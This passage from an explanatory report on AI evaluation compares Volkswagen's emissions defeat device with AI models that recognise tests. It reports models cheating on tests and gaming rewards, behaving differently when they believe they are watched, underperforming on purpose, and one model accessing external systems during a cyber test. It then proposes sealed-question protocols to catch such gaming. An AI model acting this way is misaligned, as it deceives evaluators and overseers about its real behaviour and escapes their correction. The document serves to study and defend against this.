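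Volkswagen's detector was far more precise, however. It compared each journey with stored curves for known test cycles, while a model has to guess what a test is for and often guesses wrong. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted and adapt to it. Forkast reports that in about 70% of those samples, the model was completely wrong about what behaviour the test measured.

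The largest difference between the Volkswagen case and AI is intent. Volkswagen's engineers built their detector deliberately, but nobody has to write anything similar for an AI model. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, so training can reinforce a shortcut that earns the reward. The habit may then spread to other behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Evaluation awareness has also increased as models have become more generally capable, with no sign that developers wanted it.

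Developers still have a good deal of influence over how often their models cheat. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them, and Gray Swan's rates range from under 1% to over 60% for models sold at about the same time. Although nobody designed the behaviour, a company that knows its model often cheats has chosen to release it anyway.

The two legal readings of "defeat device" would treat such a model differently. The London High Court's purpose test is hard to apply to behaviour that emerged from training. The EU court's reading depends on effects, and testers could in principle apply something similar by comparing how a model behaves in tests and in normal use. Anthropic's guidance for Claude also concerns conduct more than motive, since it calls for consistent behaviour whether or not Claude thinks anyone is testing it.

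Investigators could eventually read Volkswagen's code and find the switch, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way. A fall in detected cheating may therefore mean either that training has removed the behaviour or that the model has become better at avoiding detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved. It added that outside testers cannot settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

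## What follows for AI evaluations agreed before a model is finished?

A developer and a reviewer can agree early on what a model must show, how to score it and what result counts as a pass. The record from cars and schools suggests that they should choose the specific test questions only after the developer has stopped changing the model. Even then, a model that can tell whenever it is being tested will need checking in ordinary use.

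### Why agree early at all?

Some tests take a long time to prepare. O'Brien gives the example of uplift studies, which measure whether a model makes people better at harmful tasks. These studies need human subjects and are hard to fit into the short period before a release. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing any faults in them, running them and analysing the results. A reviewer who has already agreed the method can spend more of that time on the results.

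Checking test records for cheating also takes time, and AISI warns that faster releases could put pressure on outside evaluators to skip such work.

Agreeing on thresholds early limits bargaining. Once a model is finished, its developer has spent the money and may have a rival about to release, so any threshold the model narrowly misses will look unreasonable. But the European Commission proposed postponing its second correction for plug-in hybrids even though the date had been fixed well in advance. Early agreement helps only if later changes are difficult, or at least visible. Under the Code, a company that changes its safety framework must record what it changed and why, which makes the change visible to the regulator but does not prevent it.

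Some changes to agreed rules are justified. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test. The company also tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind. An agreement could allow stricter safeguards at any time but apply looser thresholds only to later models.

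### How a known suite shapes the model

Training usually continues after the developer has seen the suite. The developer may then add practice material that resembles the tests, which can raise scores a great deal even if no answers have leaked.

Picking the best of many versions can inflate a safety score, just as it can inflate a Chatbot Arena ranking. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each refuse 90% of all harmful requests. On a suite of 200 requests, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be about 94%. The developer may believe it has picked the safest version.

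Even an honest repair can fix only the behaviour that was tested. If a model answers dangerous questions when they are part of a short story, its developer will probably train it on more short stories. The model may learn to refuse dangerous questions in any disguise, or only in stories. Samwald and colleagues require companies to report the limits of their safety measures. One limit they give as an example is that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

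A developer would like high scores on some tests and low scores on others. High scores on safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, support a release. A high score on a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. If a model does better on the agreed refusal tests than on fresh ones, the reviewer should suspect that the improvement is specific to the agreed tests. For dangerous abilities, the warning sign is a lower score on the agreed tests, such as when a model solves 20% of the agreed hacking tasks but 35% of fresh ones of the same difficulty.

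Low scores can also help a company avoid outside evaluation, which gives it a reason to want them. Under the Code, a company can skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The company must also have no other reason to expect more risk.

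Developers do not always act on this incentive. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model was the first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and so needed stronger safeguards. Developers also have a reason to report high scores, because a reputation for powerful models attracts customers.

### What to settle early and what to leave open

The agreement should start from a claim specific enough for the tests to prove wrong, such as "The model refuses at least 85% of requests for help with biological weapons, in ten named languages and under specified kinds of attack", rather than "The model is safe". The two parties also need to agree on how many questions to ask, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use.

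The parties should decide in advance how to score cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on that choice. If they waited until they had seen the results, each could choose the scoring method that suited it.

The particular questions can wait. In Lazear's speeding model, police can announce the stretch of road they will patrol without saying where on it they will be. A reviewer can do the same in four steps:

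1. Before training ends, the reviewer writes several thousand questions across the agreed range and keeps them secret. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the collection, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question.
2. The developer freezes the model and records a fingerprint of it, along with its standing instructions and safety filters.
3. A public lottery selects the questions for the test.
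4. The reviewer runs and scores the test, then publishes the questions it used, except any that would be dangerous to release.

The lottery stops the reviewer from choosing questions that suit a conclusion it has already reached. The model's fingerprint prevents a developer from having one version tested and releasing another. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public ranking on Chatbot Arena, where it briefly came second, but released a different version to the public. Type approval has a similar safeguard, since a car maker must certify that the cars it sells match the approved type.

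Most of the other elements have precedents too.

| Element | When to settle it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, range of tasks, thresholds, scoring rules | Before training ends | Published limits of Europe's road test |
| Particular questions | After the freeze | Audit questions hidden in school tests |
| Exact test conditions | After the freeze, within agreed limits | The EPA's unannounced tests since 2015 |
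| List of test-specific tuning | At the freeze | American lists of auxiliary emission control devices |
| Who scores the test | Before training ends | New York's exam markers and Gujarat's auditors |
| Measurement in use | Method before release, results afterwards | Fuel meters in European cars |

In the list of test-specific tuning, the developer would state what training material resembled the suite, how often it ran the suite and how many versions it tried. Much of this tuning may be harmless, as most auxiliary devices in cars are. The reviewer could use the list to aim new questions at the most heavily tuned areas. A regulator could also penalise an omission without proving that the tuning misled anyone, as American regulators can with undisclosed devices.

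Independent scoring is harder to copy because Gujarat's random assignment relied on a pool of auditors who could replace one another, and few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Even so, evaluators could still be paid from a central fund and have their completed work rechecked at random.

### A worked example

Suppose a test suite contains 200 harmful requests that the developer has known for months. The frozen model refuses 180 of them, or 90%. The reviewer then tries 50 new requests, and the model refuses 36, or 72%, which is 18 percentage points lower.

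Some of that could be luck, because 50 requests are a small sample. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 31 points. Luck alone probably does not explain the difference, but its true size could be small or very large. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fresh set. With 200 fresh requests and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 10.5 to 25.5 points.

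The fresh requests may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. The reviewer can check this by giving both sets to a comparison model that has never seen the agreed requests.

| Model | Refused, 200 agreed requests | Refused, 50 fresh requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under review | 180 (90%) | 36 (72%) | 18 points |
| Comparison model | 172 (86%) | 38 (76%) | 10 points |

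Nobody could have prepared the comparison model for either set, so its 10-point drop suggests that the fresh requests are harder. The remaining 8 points of the drop in the developer's model may be specific to the agreed suite. But that 8-point estimate combines four measured percentages, each with its own error, and its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 26 points, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the developer's preparation made any difference.

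If the two models' answers were unrelated, the parties would need more than 600 fresh requests to clearly distinguish a remainder of 8 points from zero. In practice the models will often fail on the same difficult requests, so comparing them request by request should give a narrower interval. The parties should agree on the number of fresh requests early, because a developer who gets a bad result from 50 requests will reasonably object that 50 are too few.

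The pass mark needs the same adjustment. If the agreed threshold was 85% and the fresh requests are 10 points harder, the equivalent pass mark for them would be about 75%. The model passes easily on the known requests, and its 72% on the fresh ones is about 3 points below the adjusted mark, well within the margin of error. Against the original 85%, it would seem to fail badly.

A good comparison model is an earlier version of the same model, saved before the developer saw the suite. Other companies' models can also help if they have not trained on the suite. Several are better than one, because the drop from the agreed set to the fresh set may depend on how well a model scores on the agreed set. The reviewer can plot each comparison model's score on the fresh set against its score on the agreed set, fit a line, and see whether the model under review falls below it.

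Some of the fresh questions should also use a different format, because fresh questions in the old format would not reveal whether the model had practised that format. If the model scores 88% on fresh questions in the old format and 72% on equally difficult ones in a new format, it has probably memorised little but practised the old format.

A refusal test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise a developer could get 100% by making the model refuse everything.

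### Objections to sealed questions

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so a reviewer's mistakes or unfair treatment of a company could go unnoticed. Publishing the questions after use solves much of this problem, and the fingerprint shows that nobody has altered them in the meantime. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, a second reviewer with confidential access could repeat the work. Similarly, Samwald and colleagues list the secure release of test data and code to the EU's AI Office as one way to make results reproducible.

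Sealed questions may leak, and running them can be enough to expose them, because they pass through the developer's computers if the model runs there. Under the Code, companies may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. A reviewer who does not want to rely on companies to comply should treat each set of questions as usable only once, which makes sealed testing expensive.

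Fresh questions may also be flawed. Even SWE-bench Verified, whose problems people had selected for quality, contained many faulty ones, and questions that only a few people have seen are likely to contain more undetected errors. Trying the questions on comparison models first would reveal some faults. The developer should also be able to challenge questions after the test, but it will challenge only those its model failed, so the reviewer should apply the same scrutiny to a random sample of those the model passed.

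A reviewer can keep a test secret and still give developers fair notice by publishing the claim, range, threshold and a set of worked examples, so that developers know what their models must be able to do. If the reviewer kept the standard secret too, developers could rightly object that they had no fair notice. A surprise format unrelated to the claim would also be unfair, and the developer should be able to appeal against it.

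### If the model recognises every test

A model cannot have been trained on fresh questions, but it may still detect that it is being tested, because a new request for help with a nerve agent can look as artificial as an old one. A sealed test suite shares this weakness with a surprise hospital inspection, during which staff can still tell that they are being inspected.

One response is to vary the signs that might reveal a test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* proposes keeping the task the same while changing one feature at a time, in five categories:

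- the wording and format of the request
- technical details, such as the model's standing instructions
- who seems to be asking
- how closely the input resembles normal use
- signs that somebody is monitoring the model

If the model's behaviour changes sharply with one feature and hardly at all with the others, that feature has probably affected how the model treats the test. California's engineers found signs of Volkswagen's device in a similar way. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and it would miss a model that relies on a kind of clue other than these five.

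The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use. Honesty rose by about 13% and deception fell by about 25%, so the models had looked worse on the original, more artificial test. A reviewer who changes the test conditions should therefore be prepared for results to improve or worsen.

O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal activity, which could let them suppress its awareness of being tested and see how it behaves when unaware. For tests of dangerous ability, evaluators can also train the model to do its best. The Code requires companies to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and it lists further training as one way to do so.

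None of these methods guarantees that a test will look real to the next model. Only evidence from real use avoids this problem altogether, because a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it will misbehave there. But by then the model may already have caused harm. A developer can reduce that risk by releasing the model to a few users first, monitoring it closely, and stopping the release if misbehaviour reaches an agreed level.

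### What would count as normal driving?

Comparing tests with normal use requires some idea of what normal use is. The London High Court struggled to define it even for cars, which all do much the same thing. Normal use is harder to define for an AI model, because people use the same model to write poems, repair software and discuss their health, and companies keep connecting it to new tools.

The developers of the WLTP started from recordings of real journeys. An AI reviewer could similarly start from records of how people used the previous model, weight them by frequency and remove personal details. The old records will leave out some of the most important uses of a model with new abilities, so the reviewer could add planned uses. The Code already calls for tests to match the tools and software a company has planned for a model or already uses with similar ones.

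Rare misuse needs separate treatment, because a test weighted by frequency would almost never include a request for help with a biological attack. For such risks, the parties have to agree on the kinds of attacker and attack the model must withstand. Samwald and colleagues set the minimum at the skills of the misusers described in the company's own risk scenarios, so the company decides how skilled those misusers are.

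The parties need to define normal use only for the claim in question. A safety case for a coding assistant used inside one company would then provide little evidence that the same model is safe with unrestricted internet access, and the developer would need a new argument before allowing that access.

### Should a rule against gaming look to effect or purpose?

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* applies the term "defeat device" to any AI model that meets three conditions. Some feature of the input must distinguish tests from use, the model must change its behaviour because of that feature without revealing the change, and the change must improve its result on the test's stated criterion. Nobody needs to have intended the change. A model that openly refuses does not qualify, nor does one that merely performs worse on unfamiliar questions.

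The paper classifies 30 published cases and finds that 19 arose through training without anyone deliberately building the mechanism. The researchers chose cases to illustrate their categories, so the count does not show how common such behaviour is. The definition is also stretched in places, for example to include models that have memorised a benchmark's answers, which is rather different from recognising a test.

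Effect is a better criterion than purpose for deciding whether to release a model. A model that refuses dangerous requests only in tests exposes people to the same danger whether an engineer designed it that way or training produced it by accident. If purpose were the criterion, the accidental version would pass, and developers would benefit from not investigating why their model behaves differently in tests.

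Purpose matters more for punishment. It would be harsh to fine a company for an effect it looked for competently and could not have found. A company that trained its model to recognise the reviewer's questions, or knew about a large difference and concealed it, deserves a penalty. The duty to disclose test-specific tuning links the two standards, because it is easier to prove that a company failed to report tuning it knew about than that it intended to cheat.

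An effect rule needs a tolerance. Without one, every model would break the rule over some trivial difference, as nearly every car might have under the London claimants' reading. The parties can agree in advance how large a gap between scores on known and fresh questions is acceptable, after adjusting for difficulty. A larger gap would stop the release until the developer explained or removed it, even without a finding of bad faith.

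### What current rules provide

The EU's Code comes closest to this design, though it leaves companies with much of the control. The Code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding obligations. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement powers began. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

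| Element | What the Code provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | No outside reviewer has to agree to them |
| Fresh questions | Open-ended testing, and guidance on keeping test data out of training | No duty to draw questions after the freeze |
| Disclosure of tuning | A broad description of training and the limits of safety measures | No list of tuning aimed at particular tests |
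| Independent scoring | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The company chooses them |
| Measurement in use | Monitoring after release, with free access for some outside evaluators | No set method for comparing use with test results |

A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early enough for qualified ones and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. Any evaluators it appoints must be financially independent of it and free to reach their own conclusions.

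Companies must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results. Five samples can miss cheating. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that five random runs will include no cheating. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and it would need enough qualified staff to read them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs said they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

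*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* argues that current AI rules do not require audits that compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. That is largely right, but the Code addresses part of the problem. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and companies must ensure that their test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere.

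OpenAI sets its own thresholds in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how these practices fit the EU Code and California's law on advanced AI.

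OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any advanced training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Reviewing a model during training could catch problems that a final test would miss, but it also gives developers more opportunities to adjust the model to the reviewer's methods.

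OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside assessors to work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The arrangement covers the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It may provide some of the deep access that METR had said outside testers need. But the company still runs it as a pilot, and a regulator could not rely on it as Gujarat relied on auditors that the state had assigned.

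State testing is less formal in Britain and the United States. In its first year, Britain's AISI chose to test systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It can use classified national security knowledge that private testers lack, but it has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs pointed out in 2025. O'Brien says its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the time and model access for rigorous testing, and he wants Congress to consider requiring secure access for outside evaluators. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress passes them, the company supports state laws, including Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.
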